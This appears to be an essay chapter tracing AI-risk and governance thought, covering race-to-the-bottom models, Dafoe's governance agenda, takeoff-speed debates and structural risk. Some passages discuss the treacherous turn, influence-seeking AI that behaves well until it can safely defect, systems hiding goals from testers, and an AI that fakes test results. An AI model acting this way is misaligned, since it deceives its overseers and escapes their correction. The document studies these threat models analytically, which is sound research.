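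Only the winner's precautions affect what happens next. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, and one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams are racing, with *μ* and *e* both equal to 1, and neither team knows its own capability or the other's. If both choose total safety, each has a half chance of winning and there is no chance of disaster. If one team lowers its safety to 0.99, its chance of winning rises by about 0.01. Winning is worth 1 more than losing, so its expected gain is about 0.01. It also adds a 0.01 risk of disaster in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, which is an expected loss of 0.005. The team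 therefore gains on balance by lowering its safety, and the other team has the same incentive.

Both teams stop cutting safety at a level of 0.5. A victory by either team would then end in disaster half the time, so winning is worth only 0.5 more than losing. A further cut of 0.01 would gain a team 0.005, which equals the expected loss from the added risk of disaster. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither team can do better by changing its choice alone. The chance of disaster is 50%, and each team's expected payoff is 0.25, when both could have had 0.5 by keeping to total safety. They would agree to do that if they could trust each other to keep the agreement.

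In general, when nobody knows any capabilities, the equilibrium safety level is

*s* = *μ* / (*e* × *n*)

or 1 if that fraction comes to more than 1. Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability (private information) and for teams that know everybody's (public information). With *μ* = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | No information | Private information | Public information |
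|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More teams usually means more danger. With five teams, each wins only a fifth of the time, so it has less reason to worry about the effects of its own carelessness, while the reward for taking risks stays the same. But when teams know only their own capability, and capability matters enough, more teams means less danger, because weak teams take the biggest risks and are less likely to win against a large field. With *μ* = 5 and an enmity of 0.5, the risk is about 3% for two teams and 1.3% for five.

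Lower enmity always reduces the danger, because losing to a friendly rival isn't so bad. With two teams and no information, halving the enmity removes the danger completely. Armstrong and colleagues suggested lowering enmity by building trust between nations, sharing discoveries and merging projects, and mergers would also reduce the number of teams. The risk also falls as *μ* rises, since precautions then set a team back relatively little. They thought people could do little to raise *μ* except steer research towards kinds of AI where taking risks gains a team little.

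Knowing each other's capabilities can make teams less safe, a result that surprised even the researchers who derived it. Suppose everyone knows that the leader has a capability of 0.8 and its rival 0.5, and that enmity is 1. If the leader chooses total safety, the rival can overtake it by lowering its own safety a little below 0.7, and has reason to do so. The leader can prevent this only by lowering its own safety to 0.3, so that the rival couldn't win even with no precautions. The winner then has a 70% chance of causing a disaster. With a lead of 0.6, the leader could keep its safety at 0.6. In general, when information is public, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. A close race is therefore more dangerous, but teams that don't know it is close have no reason to lower their safety in response.

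The paper's abstract is too strong in saying that the danger increases the more teams know. Having no information is the safest case throughout, but at an enmity of 0.5, the table shows less risk when teams know everyone's capabilities than when they know only their own. The body of the paper notes this exception.

### What the model leaves out

The highest risk estimates depend on an enmity of 1, which means that a team sees no difference between a rival's safe, successful AI and a global disaster. Some governments might feel that way about an enemy, but it would be strange for one Californian company to feel that way about another. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that the model also simplifies by giving every team the same payoff of 0 after a disaster.

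The model's definition of success matters more for the question of whether alignment is the whole problem. The model assumes that alignment is possible, since any team can make its AI completely safe by going slower. It also counts only one kind of disaster. If a brutal dictatorship wins with *s* = 1, the model puts the chance of disaster at zero, even though the dictatorship's rivals may be miserable. Competition, trust and the number of projects matter only because they affect the precautions the winner takes. This is claim (a), that politics matters because it decides whether alignment gets done, and someone who held the alignment-first view could accept the whole paper.

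Each team also makes its choice once and can't react to what the others do. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. When the better system gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If the risk is low, they race. If it is high, racing at full speed forever is not an equilibrium, because even a selfish firm would rather hold back than risk losing everything. At intermediate levels of risk, the firms could either race or hold back.

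Their result on secrecy has the opposite implication to the 2013 one. If a firm can hide its progress for a while, it can build a bigger lead before its rival responds, which makes mutual restraint harder to sustain. The two results are compatible because teams that choose only once can use information about a rival only to calculate how much safety to give up, while teams that can respond to each other can also use it to check that the other is holding back. Real developers make many decisions over several years, so the newer model seems a better guide to whether they should be open about their capabilities.

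*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) includes a simpler game with a similar pattern. Two players who both develop safely get 59 points each. A player who develops unsafely against a safe one gets 121.6 if nothing goes wrong, and the safe player gets 5.4. Two unsafe players get 68 each if nothing goes wrong. Suppose unsafe development carries a probability *p* of losing everything. Against a safe player, unsafe development has the higher expected score until 121.6 × (1 − *p*) falls below 59, at a *p* of about 0.515. Against an unsafe player, it has the higher expected score until 68 × (1 − *p*) falls below 5.4, at about 0.921. Between those values, each player does best by matching what they expect the other to do, so both being safe and both being unsafe are stable outcomes.

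It is now uncontroversial among people who model races between developers that competition can lead to underinvestment in safety. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) presents this mechanism as familiar and tries to measure how large the effect is.

### Openness and the leader's margin

In January 2017, Bostrom spoke to AI researchers at a conference in Asilomar, California. In his slides, *Interactions between the AI Control Problem and the Governance Problem*, he asked what people can do now to make a good outcome as likely as possible, and listed three tasks: solve intelligence, solve scalable control, and solve the AI governance problem. "Scalable control" means methods that keep working as systems become more capable, so it is close to alignment. Including governance in the list was a change from the earlier focus on alignment alone, but governance was still a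 much less developed subject. The slide on technical research lists eleven topics, from interpretability to agents that imitate people, while the only text on the governance slide is its title and an ellipsis.

The rest of the talk was about openness, which was topical because OpenAI had promised to share its research widely. Bostrom observed that openness narrows the gap between the leading developer and the next one. He guessed that the gap might be a couple of years if developers shared little and a few months if they shared a lot. With complete openness, there would be no gap. A smaller gap has the advantage of making it harder for a small group to keep all the benefits to itself.

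A close race also takes away the time a careful leader might need. Suppose making a finished system safe takes six months of extra work. A leader two years ahead can do this and still be first, but one three months ahead has to choose between safety and winning. Scott Alexander made much the same point in 2015 with his example of Dr Amoral. The race model with public information expresses it as a formula, in which the leader's level of safety is proportional to its lead.

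Bostrom named three conditions, any one of which he thought would lead to "doom", apparently in a world where the leader has little or no margin. The first is that safety might need significant extra work after the AI is complete, and the second is that safe operation might at first make a system perform significantly worse. In both cases, openness is dangerous because it stops developers from making their systems safe. The third, which he called the vulnerable world hypothesis, is that at some level of technology, attack might become so much easier than defence that any small, competent group could destroy the world, whatever everyone else did afterwards.

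The last condition, a vulnerable world, doesn't require misalignment. If a perfectly obedient AI helps a few people design a doomsday weapon that nobody can defend against, more careful alignment work won't help. This condition therefore supports the earlier claim (c), that catastrophe can come from AI without any misaligned system, while the other two support claim (a). Bostrom presented the three together without noting this difference, perhaps because the practical advice was the same for all of them.

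That advice was "openness for now", with preparations for less openness later. Leading groups that trusted one another would coordinate or even pool their research. They would develop the ability to hold back scientific results until it was safe to share them, and commit credibly to sharing benefits and influence. In the race model, a promise to share would lower enmity, because a team that expects a fair share of a rival's success has less reason to neglect safety. But an outsider might reasonably ask who decides which groups are trusted, and why a government left out of the pool would believe the promise.

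### Dafoe's agenda

The political scientist Allan Dafoe, who worked with Bostrom at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, began drafting a research agenda for the new field in 2017 and released version 1.0 in August 2018. In *AI Governance*, Dafoe (2018) asks the reader to imagine that a leading laboratory expects to reach superhuman abilities in areas such as hacking, persuasion or strategy within 6 to 24 months, with a big push. Nobody knows which abilities will come first or how hard it will be to make them safe. He defines the governance problem as preparing for that situation and for any other major effects advanced AI might have.

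He divided the work into three clusters and explained them by comparison with building a city:

- **The technical landscape** is about what is possible and what it costs, like the strength and price of steel. Researchers would try to forecast AI progress and find out how expensive safety is.
- **AI politics** is about the conflicting aims of the people involved, who in a city would be the developers, residents and businesses. It covers domestic politics, the world economy and international security, including races.
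- **AI ideal governance** is the master plan. It asks what people would build together if they could cooperate well enough, and Dafoe said it was the least developed part of the field.

The agenda names four sources of catastrophe, of which misaligned superintelligence is only one. AI could help a totalitarian government keep power, because lie detectors, constant surveillance and autonomous weapons would let a ruler do without the willing soldiers and officials that dictators have always needed. It could lead to a war between great powers, possibly nuclear, if a state attacked because it feared falling behind or if a crisis escalated faster than people could manage. Even if humanity avoided all of these, competition could gradually make people give up what they value, because any group that spent resources on its own values instead of on keeping up would lose power to groups that didn't.

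This is a clear break with the idea that nearly everything depends on the goals of the first superintelligence, because systems that do exactly what their users ask could contribute to three of the four catastrophes. Dafoe also distinguished accidents, which come from a particular system, from systemic risks, which emerge when many agents compete and cooperate. He later developed this idea under the name "structural risk". Dafoe, a newcomer with different training, added to the list of dangers in the agenda without rejecting the older arguments. He repeated Bostrom's orthogonality thesis and warnings that machines might seek power and fool their testers, and he named Yudkowsky, Soares, Shulman and Bostrom in the acknowledgements.

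### Could good institutions be enough?

Dafoe also wrote that having the right institutions, a term he used to include norms, might be "close to a necessary and sufficient condition" for dealing adequately with these risks. Without them, he thought, perhaps only a "technical miracle" would get humanity through safely.

In a footnote to the agenda, Dafoe allows that AI safety and AI governance together make up all the work needed to build beneficial AI, which implies that institutions alone can't be sufficient. The natural way to reconcile this with his claim about institutions is that good ones would make sure the safety work gets done, by paying for it, allowing time for it and stopping anyone who skips it. On this reading, Dafoe hoped that good politics would take care of alignment, the reverse of Yudkowsky's alignment-first hope that an aligned superintelligence would take care of the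 politics.

Whether institutions can do that depends on how hard alignment is. Dafoe described a range of opinions on this, measured by how much safety adds to the cost of developing a system. Institutions would need to do something different at each level of added cost.

| Difficulty of safety | Extra cost | What institutions would have to do about misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | About 1–10% | Perhaps little, since most developers would pay willingly |
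| Medium | About 10–100% | Make sure that developers pay, if profit and rivalry tempt them not to |
| Hard or near impossible | Over 100%, perhaps far over | Delay superintelligence for a long time, or prevent it |

The claim is most convincing in the middle row, though Dafoe noted that people disagree even there. Some expect companies to have good enough incentives already, or to acquire them after a few accidents that the world survives. Others expect profit, overconfidence and wishful thinking to outweigh caution. On the most worrying version of this view, alignment wouldn't be hard if developers had two years to work on a finished system, but would be almost impossible if they didn't. An institution that could guarantee those two years would therefore make success much more likely.

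If alignment turned out to be technically infeasible, institutions could in principle still be enough, but only if they stopped anyone from building a superintelligence. Dafoe suggested that this might require centralised control over AI development, or extensive surveillance of AI projects and a "ready ability to shut them down".

The ban would have to last as long as people could build the machine, possibly forever, and each improvement in computers would make it harder to enforce. An authority with enough surveillance to enforce it would also have many of the tools that Dafoe feared a totalitarian government would use. He knew this and wanted institutions that could resist both dictators and oppressive majorities, but he had no design for one. And if superintelligence is the only way to reach most of humanity's potential, a permanent ban would be an existential catastrophe on a broad reading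 of the term, though a much milder one than extinction.

Dafoe's own list of what helps countries to cooperate isn't encouraging either. He suggested that agreements are more likely when:

1. both sides see a great deal to gain;
2. they already trust each other;
3. they agree on what compliance means;
4. they can check compliance easily;
5. being cheated wouldn't be disastrous;
6. there is little temptation to cheat.

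He thought that AI compared badly with other areas on the last four. He was more hopeful about the first two. Countries might come to see unrestricted racing as an existential risk, and in 2018 he judged relations between China and the West to be fairly cooperative by the standards of past arms races, though they have since worsened. He also hoped for creative technical ways to make checks easier and cheating less dangerous.

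Dafoe's list of possible institutions ranges from an international agency that sets safety standards to one that controls dangerous AI development, which would need a monopoly outside the great powers' control. The United States proposed something similar for nuclear technology in the 1946 Baruch Plan, which Dafoe cites as a failure worth studying. A standards agency seems feasible but could hardly enforce a permanent ban. An agency with a monopoly might be able to, but the great powers would have to give up an enormous amount to create it.

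Whether the "right" institutions are sufficient depends on what "right" means. If it means whichever institutions would solve the problem, they are sufficient by definition, just as alignment with humanity's idealised values was. If it means institutions that real governments might agree to in time, they are probably not sufficient if alignment is infeasible, and may not be if it is only very hard.

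The other half of the claim, that institutions are necessary, has a similar weakness. Easy and reliable alignment might count as the technical miracle, but it would deal with only one of the four sources of catastrophe. A dictator could still use obedient machines, for example. To remove the need for good institutions, the miracle would have to be a benevolent superintelligence able to keep the peace, which is roughly what Yudkowsky had originally wanted. The disagreement between the two views depends heavily on whether one expects a single system to gain that kind of power.

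### Policy under superintelligence, and misuse before it

In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (2018), Bostrom, Dafoe and Carrick Flynn tried to say something useful about good policy to people who disagree about politics, such as how much governments should care about economic equality. They asked in which direction each person's view ought to move if superintelligence were coming, without trying to settle whose view is right. However much a person cares about equality today, some feature of the new situation might be a reason to care more, or to care about a different kind of equality. They compared the result to a vector field, a map with an arrow at every point, because it gives each person a direction to move in without requiring everyone to end up with the same view.

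They grouped the arrows under efficiency, allocation, population and process. Efficiency is the most relevant here because it lists the risk of destruction by AI separately from the risk of "catastrophic global coordination failures". Races appear under coordination, since competing developers may refuse to wait for safety tests or may avoid control methods that slow their systems down. Coordination also includes two problems that better alignment wouldn't remove. The first is that superintelligence could help people invent a cheap doomsday device. The second would arise if AI systems turn out to have interests of their own. A country that protected such digital minds from exploitation might lose business to countries that didn't, so standards would fall everywhere.

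The paper also gives reasons not to delay too long. Superintelligence might bring medicine that could save people alive now, so anyone who cares about their own or their family's survival has a reason to want it to arrive in time. That interest conflicts with the long or permanent delay that institutions would have to enforce if alignment proved very hard.

Older strategic ideas also persisted. Bostrom and colleagues mention one way to prevent a failure of coordination, which is to choose a path that gives some actor a decisive strategic advantage, to be used if necessary to stabilise the world. Such an advantage, which in *Superintelligence* was the main reason to fear a misaligned machine, is here a possible tool of governance, though a frightening one if the wrong government held it.

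Governance researchers were also becoming interested in nearer-term problems. In February 2018, Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin and two dozen co-authors from universities, companies and campaign groups published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*. They looked about five years ahead and considered attacks on computers, on people and property, and on politics, such as automated fraud emails, swarms of drones and convincing fake videos. All of these involve systems that do what their users want, so the report established misuse as a concern separate from misalignment. It didn't try to show that misuse could be an existential danger, and it left out races to the bottom on safety because those can happen without anyone intending harm. Its suggestions included assessing the risks of some results before publishing them, a modest version of Bostrom's point about openness.

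### Places to work on governance

Dafoe's group in Oxford began as the Governance of AI Program, part of Bostrom's institute. By the time of the 2018 agenda it was called the Centre for the Governance of AI, and in 2021 it became an independent organisation. Dafoe wanted to recruit political scientists, economists and specialists in international security, and warned against "trying to reinvent good governance" when whole disciplines had studied the subject for generations.

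In early 2019, Georgetown University in Washington opened the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) with a large grant from Open Philanthropy, which had published the earlier conversation about MIRI's strategy. CSET's founding director, Jason Matheny, had run a research agency for the American intelligence services, and Shulman and Armstrong had cited his 2007 article on reducing the risk of human extinction. Helen Toner, whom Dafoe thanked in his agenda, joined the founding staff.

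CSET's main audience was the US government, and it studied practical subjects such as computer chips, skilled workers and China's AI industry. An analyst there could do good work on export controls without having an opinion about the goals of the first superintelligence. That made it much easier for CSET to hire people from outside the original community, who had never held the alignment-first view.

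## Doubts about a sudden jump and a single dominant system, 2016–2020

The case for putting alignment above everything else relied on the assumption that a single system would pull far ahead of the rest of the world. Robin Hanson had disputed this assumption in 2008, and from about 2016 people inside the AI risk community did too, including some who worked on alignment full time.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, published the post *Takeoff speeds* in February 2018. Ben Garfinkel wrote in *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode* that he thought it had been "pretty influential" within the community, though he saw no clear reason why someone couldn't have written it in the mid-2000s.

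Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. At 3% growth, output takes about 23 years to double. Doubling it in four years requires about 19% growth a year, so even a "slow" takeoff would be very fast by ordinary standards. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares this kind of progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but too steep to ski down safely. The post describes a model by Tom Davidson in which AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. In the model, significantly superhuman systems follow within another year.

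Christiano's main argument is that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one. That AI would already transform the economy and give its owners almost as much military power. Superintelligence would therefore arrive in a world full of powerful AI and would not automatically give its owner a decisive advantage. Slow takeoff in this sense means that AI has large effects *earlier* relative to the arrival of superintelligence, which people can easily miss when they hear the word "slow".

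Humans are the obvious counterexample to steady progress. Chimpanzees have brains much like ours, but they haven't developed advanced technology. Christiano replied that evolution never selected chimps for the ability to build technology, whereas engineers will try to make AI useful at every stage, so its usefulness should rise fairly steadily.

In 2021, Yudkowsky and Christiano published a discussion in which Yudkowsky answered the post passage by passage. He agreed that every breakthrough has precursors, but denied that a precursor with 95% of the technology has even 10% of the effect. An hour before the first nuclear reactor went critical in Chicago, it was almost critical but useless as a power source. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, added little to earlier AI technology but broke the trend in how well machines played. Yudkowsky also expected regulation to hide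 the effects of weaker systems. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day changes little if approval takes months, so he thought growth might stay near 5% a year until an AI that could get around everybody appeared and killed everyone.

Yudkowsky seems right that the economic test is demanding, since a gradual rise in capability could fail it just because hospitals and offices adopt new technology slowly. But slow adoption doesn't give any one developer a lead. Several companies could have similar systems and be waiting for permission to use them. Whether one system will dominate depends more on the gap between the best system and its rivals than on the growth rate. Yudkowsky's case for a large gap relies on his other argument, that a small technical step can bring a very large gain in general ability. Human evolution is a real example of this, but it's hard to know how much to conclude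 from one example. Christiano wasn't certain either, and still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

### Superintelligence as a set of services

Eric Drexler, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, questioned whether superintelligence would be a single machine. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) collected documents he had shared with AI safety researchers since December 2016. He began by noting that companies already supplied AI as services, such as translation, speech recognition and search. AI research also consists of separate tasks, such as designing chips or looking for better training methods, and AI can speed up each of them. Progress could therefore accelerate enormously across many systems without any one system rewriting itself. Drexler called the end result *comprehensive AI services*.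 These would include developing new services, so together the systems could do any job that people might want a superintelligent agent to do.

His main example is translation. A superhuman translator could draw on deep knowledge of psychology, history and chemistry, but its task would still be to turn one text into another. Developers who trained it for quality and efficiency would be training it to use all its computing power for translating and none for plans about the future of the world.

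Drexler used Bostrom's orthogonality thesis to support this. If any level of intelligence can be combined with any goal, a highly intelligent system can have a small goal that it completes in a few seconds. Bostrom had argued that machines with very different goals would all try to gain resources and avoid being switched off, but for a translation system both would be a waste of effort.

People could still build the kind of agent that Bostrom feared, but on Drexler's account it would arrive in a world that already had superintelligent services, including security services that might contain it. He thought a well-prepared world could be safe even with unaligned superintelligent agents in it. This goes further than Christiano, because it questions whether every powerful agent must be aligned. Drexler concluded that problems about what AI systems might choose to do are "relatively tractable",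 which leaves the question of what humans might choose to do with them. He expected services to help criminals as well as everyone else, and to make seductive and addictive products easier to create.

Drexler's argument is weakest on whether people would be content with services. He accepted that they would want some systems that plan and act in the world, but thought leaders would keep strategic decisions for themselves, because speed matters less in those decisions and there is time to judge the advice. *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), which followed several conversations with Drexler, called the ideas well worth engaging with but questioned many of the conclusions. An owner who wants to make money with as little supervision as possible has good reason to prefer an agent, and AI companies have since put much effort into general-purpose agents that work on long tasks alone.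 That counts against Drexler's view that such agents would offer little extra value. His idea that AI would take over AI research task by task has held up better.

### The paperclip factory

In *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, a talk to effective altruists in London, Garfinkel (2018) described what he called the "basic standard disaster scenario". In this scenario, a single system makes a massive jump in ability, researchers give it a simple goal, and it pursues the goal far too literally. In the usual toy example, the owner of a paperclip factory finds a superintelligent machine on the doorstep and gives it the goal "maximize paperclip production". The machine then takes over the world's resources to make paperclips.

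Garfinkel doubted several parts of this. He referred his audience to Christiano and the researcher Katja Grace for reasons to doubt the jump. He also pointed out that the story reverses the order of events. In machine learning, developers usually start giving a system feedback on its behaviour while it is still weak, and it becomes more capable as the feedback continues. Nobody can write down exactly what we value, but machines have learned to recognise faces and fly helicopters even though nobody can write down exactly how to do those things either.

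These are good objections to the factory story, but they are weaker against the treacherous turn, because a system could learn from feedback exactly what its trainers want and produce it for its own reasons.

Garfinkel also objected that most of the published case consisted of one book and a collection of essays by Yudkowsky, largely written before the rise of deep learning, the method behind nearly all current AI. Many AI researchers found short versions of the argument implausible, but hardly any had written a detailed rebuttal, so nobody could say how well it would stand up to one. He warned of "justification drift", in which a community stays interested in a subject while its reasons keep changing. This can be a sign of motivated reasoning, but it can also happen because people find better reasons, and an observer can't easily tell which.

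He still thought that even an uncertain case justified more work on the subject, because by his estimate fewer than a hundred people in the world were working on the technical or governance problems with the very long term in mind. 80,000 Hours covered his criticisms at much greater length in its 2020 interview, which discusses the idea of a sudden, isolated superintelligence under the name "brain in a box".

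### With a whimper or with a bang

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes two connected ways in which existing institutions might fail to cope with AI even if it improves gradually. Both occur in a world where people already use AI throughout the economy, and neither requires a single machine to surprise its makers and seize power.

The first begins with the difference between what people want and what they can measure. A police force wants less crime, but the figure it can easily track is *reported* crime. Suppose it uses AI to search a vast number of strategies for ones that lower that figure. Some will do so by preventing crime, others by discouraging complaints, hiding the force's failures or giving the public a false sense of security.

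For a while, officials can notice the problem and choose a better measure. Eventually the system becomes too complicated for people to work out how to fix it, so they use AI for the repairs as well, and that AI also needs a measurable target. Christiano expected the same to happen to companies, investors and legislatures. Many people would get richer in the meantime, and there might never be a moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong. A country that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily. People would gradually lose the ability to steer their own society, which Christiano called "going out with a whimper".

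The "bang" comes from systems that seek influence. Training searches through many ways of behaving and keeps the ones that score well. A system that sought influence for its own purposes would also score well, because pleasing its trainers is a good way to gain influence. Feedback could therefore fail even though, as Garfinkel said, it comes before the system is powerful.

Christiano didn't know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems. AI systems might acquire roughly the right goals while they were still too simple to scheme, but he found it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default. Influence-seeking systems would be useful and well behaved as long as people could recover from many of them failing at once. Then, during a war or a serious cyberattack, some would stop cooperating, their failures would set off others, and people would be unable to get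 rid of them afterwards.

Christiano presented both stories as the most important problems "if we fail to solve intent alignment", meaning if we can't build AI that tries to do what its users want. He counted the police example as misalignment because the police wanted less crime, though it may look like an ordinary institutional failure since the AI does lower the number it was told to lower. He dropped the sudden jump and the single dominant system but kept misalignment as the cause of the disaster, so *What failure looks like* is compatible with the alignment-first view.

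Gradual progress does remove one reason for that view. In Bostrom's argument, an aligned superintelligence could prevent wars and rival AIs because nobody could resist it. If many comparable systems have different owners, none of them could do that. This leaves open the possibility that things go badly even when every system is aligned, but showing that they would takes a separate argument about misuse, war or competition.

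### Which steps need the jump

Adamczewski (2019), in *A shift in arguments for AI risk*, identified three steps in the argument of *Superintelligence* that depend on AI improving in a sudden jump rather than gradually: the treacherous turn, the claim that people can't solve alignment by trial and error, and the decisive strategic advantage. One reader of his post added that many people who worried about a jump thought it less than 50% likely, but likely enough to prepare for. For them, the original argument keeps some force even if gradual progress is more likely.

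The treacherous turn is easier to believe if a system goes from harmless to unstoppable almost at once. The alignment researcher Rohin Shah noted that without a jump we would presumably see weaker systems fail to hide their goals, or try to deceive people and get caught. One reply, from Yudkowsky's discussion with Christiano, is that an AI that could hide only 95% of what it was doing would expect to be caught, so it wouldn't try anything. An even weaker one might avoid whatever its operators disliked, and they would congratulate themselves on how good it was. Christiano also worried that people who were good at fixing small failures might never see a medium-sized one that alarmed them enough to act.

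Even without a sudden jump, a system therefore still has a reason to behave well until it can safely stop. But it is no longer nearly certain that nobody will get a warning. Over several years, with many developers watching many systems, there is a much better chance that one of the systems will misjudge its own abilities and give itself away.

The biggest benefit of gradual progress seems to be that it allows trial and error. If early systems are misaligned but weak, people can correct them before they become dangerous. But Shah thought the misalignment might be apparent and still be hard to fix, and that people might keep using the system because it was "aligned enough" to be useful at that level of ability. For example, a company might know that its AI sometimes fakes test results, have no reliable fix, and keep it anyway because it does the work of a thousand employees. Shah expected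 humanity to deal with such problems, but he said that this came mostly from a general faith in people, and that nobody yet had a good account of why the problem wouldn't arise or how it would be fixed.

Another commenter imagined decades of worsening accidents, in which some countries banned AI research while others sped it up in the hope that smarter systems would help with alignment. This commenter was confident that a takeoff lasting 200 years would be slow enough, but became less sure the shorter the takeoff was.

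Trial and error also works only if a correction that succeeds on a weak system still succeeds on a much stronger one, and if developers are willing to stop and make it. Their willingness depends partly on their rivals, as in the race models, so gradual progress can make politics more important even to someone worried only about alignment. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* concludes that a slow takeoff is likelier to end well but isn't unambiguously safer. In a slow takeoff, governments would have to deal with the most dangerous systems after AI had already brought massive economic and technological change.

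Gradual progress most weakens the case for a **decisive strategic advantage**. To dominate the world, a system has to be much more powerful than every other system, and under gradual progress the second-best system is usually nearly as good. Adamczewski found that Christiano and Grace relied instead on a comparison between AI systems and humans. If AIs as a group become far more capable than people, their goals could shape the future even if no single AI is in charge. He added that Christiano and Grace seemed undecided about whether to call the resulting loss of human values an existential risk.

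### How far ahead the leader is in 2026

No developer had a large public lead at the end of 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all had models near the front. This is much closer to the crowded field Christiano expected than to a lone project in a basement.

Public comparisons, though, mostly cover models that anyone can use, and the leading companies have stronger ones they haven't released. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because of the model's hacking ability. A developer's lead could also be larger in one dangerous ability, such as hacking, than it is on average.

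A lead of a few months matters more when takeoff is steeper. If the amount of research a developer's AI can do doubles every year, a developer four months ahead has about 26% more research capacity than its nearest rival. If the amount doubles every month, the same lead gives it sixteen times as much, although progress is continuous in both cases. A rival four months behind would have plenty of time to respond in Davidson's model, where takeoff lasts several years, but no time in Yudkowsky's scenario.

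## Arguments that disaster is possible even if each AI system is aligned, 2019–2021

If AI improves gradually, many people will own powerful systems at the same time. Between 2019 and 2021, several writers argued that this could end in disaster even if every system did what its owner wanted, because wars and markets can produce results that nobody involved chose.

At the time, people usually sorted AI risks into accidents, where a system behaves in a way nobody intended, and misuse, where somebody uses a system to do harm. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, the political scientists Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) thought this left a lot out, because both labels direct attention to the last step before the harm, such as a careless engineer's mistake or a malicious user's act. They suggested also looking at the circumstances that led to that step. If the danger would have been about the same with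 a better engineer or a kinder user, the cause lies mostly in the incentives. They compared this to asking why a slope has become steep enough for avalanches, since almost anything might set one off.

Their historical example was the First World War, which, on one prominent account, Europe's railways helped to cause. Interlocking timetables meant that governments had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. The trains worked as intended and nobody misused them. This kind of danger is called *structural risk*, where harm arises mainly from incentives and competition rather than from any single actor's malice or error.

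### Missiles, sensors and emergency brakes

Nuclear deterrence shows how AI could make war more likely by changing incentives, even if it does exactly what its operators want. A nuclear power is fairly safe from attack as long as enough of its weapons would survive a first strike for it to retaliate. Its submarines would usually survive because they are hard to find. But a rival might be able to track most of them by using AI to combine satellite images with data from undersea sensors. In a crisis, the country with the submarines would then have a reason to fire before it lost the ability to do so. Its rival would know this and have a reason to fire even earlier. This could happen even if both governments wanted only to defend themselves and the war involved no AI weapons.

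The rivalry also affects how people use AI. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, who thought the United States would adopt autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did and gained an advantage from "operating at machine speed". A government may therefore deploy a system it knows is accident-prone to avoid being slower than its adversaries.

They found the same pattern in a 2018 crash in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that a jumpy car would look bad next to competitors' cars. They also wanted to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit.

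The Uber crash is an example of competition making a system less safe, so it supports claim (a), that whether alignment gets done depends on politics. The nuclear example supports claim (c), that catastrophe can happen without misalignment. Zwetsloot and Dafoe treated them together because fixing either problem requires regulators or treaties to change everyone's incentives at once. They didn't try to show that either danger was existential, and they said it remained to be seen how plausible the nuclear scenario was.

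### Whether "structural" is a separate category

The Uber crash is also an accident, so the three labels overlap. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* (2022), which Jess Whittlestone co-wrote, recommends treating structure as a perspective on any risk. It argues that it makes little sense to ask what share of existential risk from AI is structural, but that people can ask how much incentives contributed to a particular danger and how much changing them would help. One of the post's writers went further in the comments, saying that the whole abstraction mostly added confusion. Things go wrong because of malice, incompetence or incentives, and often because of all three.

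In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI researcher Krueger (2023) thought the large majority of existential risk ("x-risk") from AI was structural, like climate change. Krueger argued that "misuse" is misleading because almost nobody wants to destroy the world, and that "accident" is too lenient on the many people who will accept some risk to the world for a large personal benefit.

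Several readers defended the word "accident". Rohin Shah pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, wanted a term for an AI that kills everyone *against* the wishes of the people who switched it on, because newcomers often assume the worry is about a villain giving the order. But Byrnes agreed that "accident" and "misuse" don't cover everything. Neither word fits well if two countries fight a war with obedient AIs and everybody dies in the crossfire.

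The overlap makes it hard to add up the risks in each category. It matters less for deciding whether alignment is enough, because a simpler test is whether the harm would still have happened if every system had done what its users wanted. A car that reliably avoided pedestrians wouldn't have killed one, but sensors that reliably found submarines would have increased the nuclear danger.

### Danger without a superintelligence

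In 2020, Dafoe connected structural risk to the question of what advanced AI will look like, and described three perspectives on that question. From the *superintelligence* perspective, the main concern is one AI agent, or a few, with abilities vastly beyond those of humans. In the *ecology* perspective, there are many different kinds of systems, some of them agents and others more like Drexler's services or like companies. In the third, AI is a *general-purpose technology*, like steam power or electricity. On this view, even fairly mundane systems could change the world by making surveillance cheaper, reducing the share of income that goes to workers or undermining nuclear deterrence.

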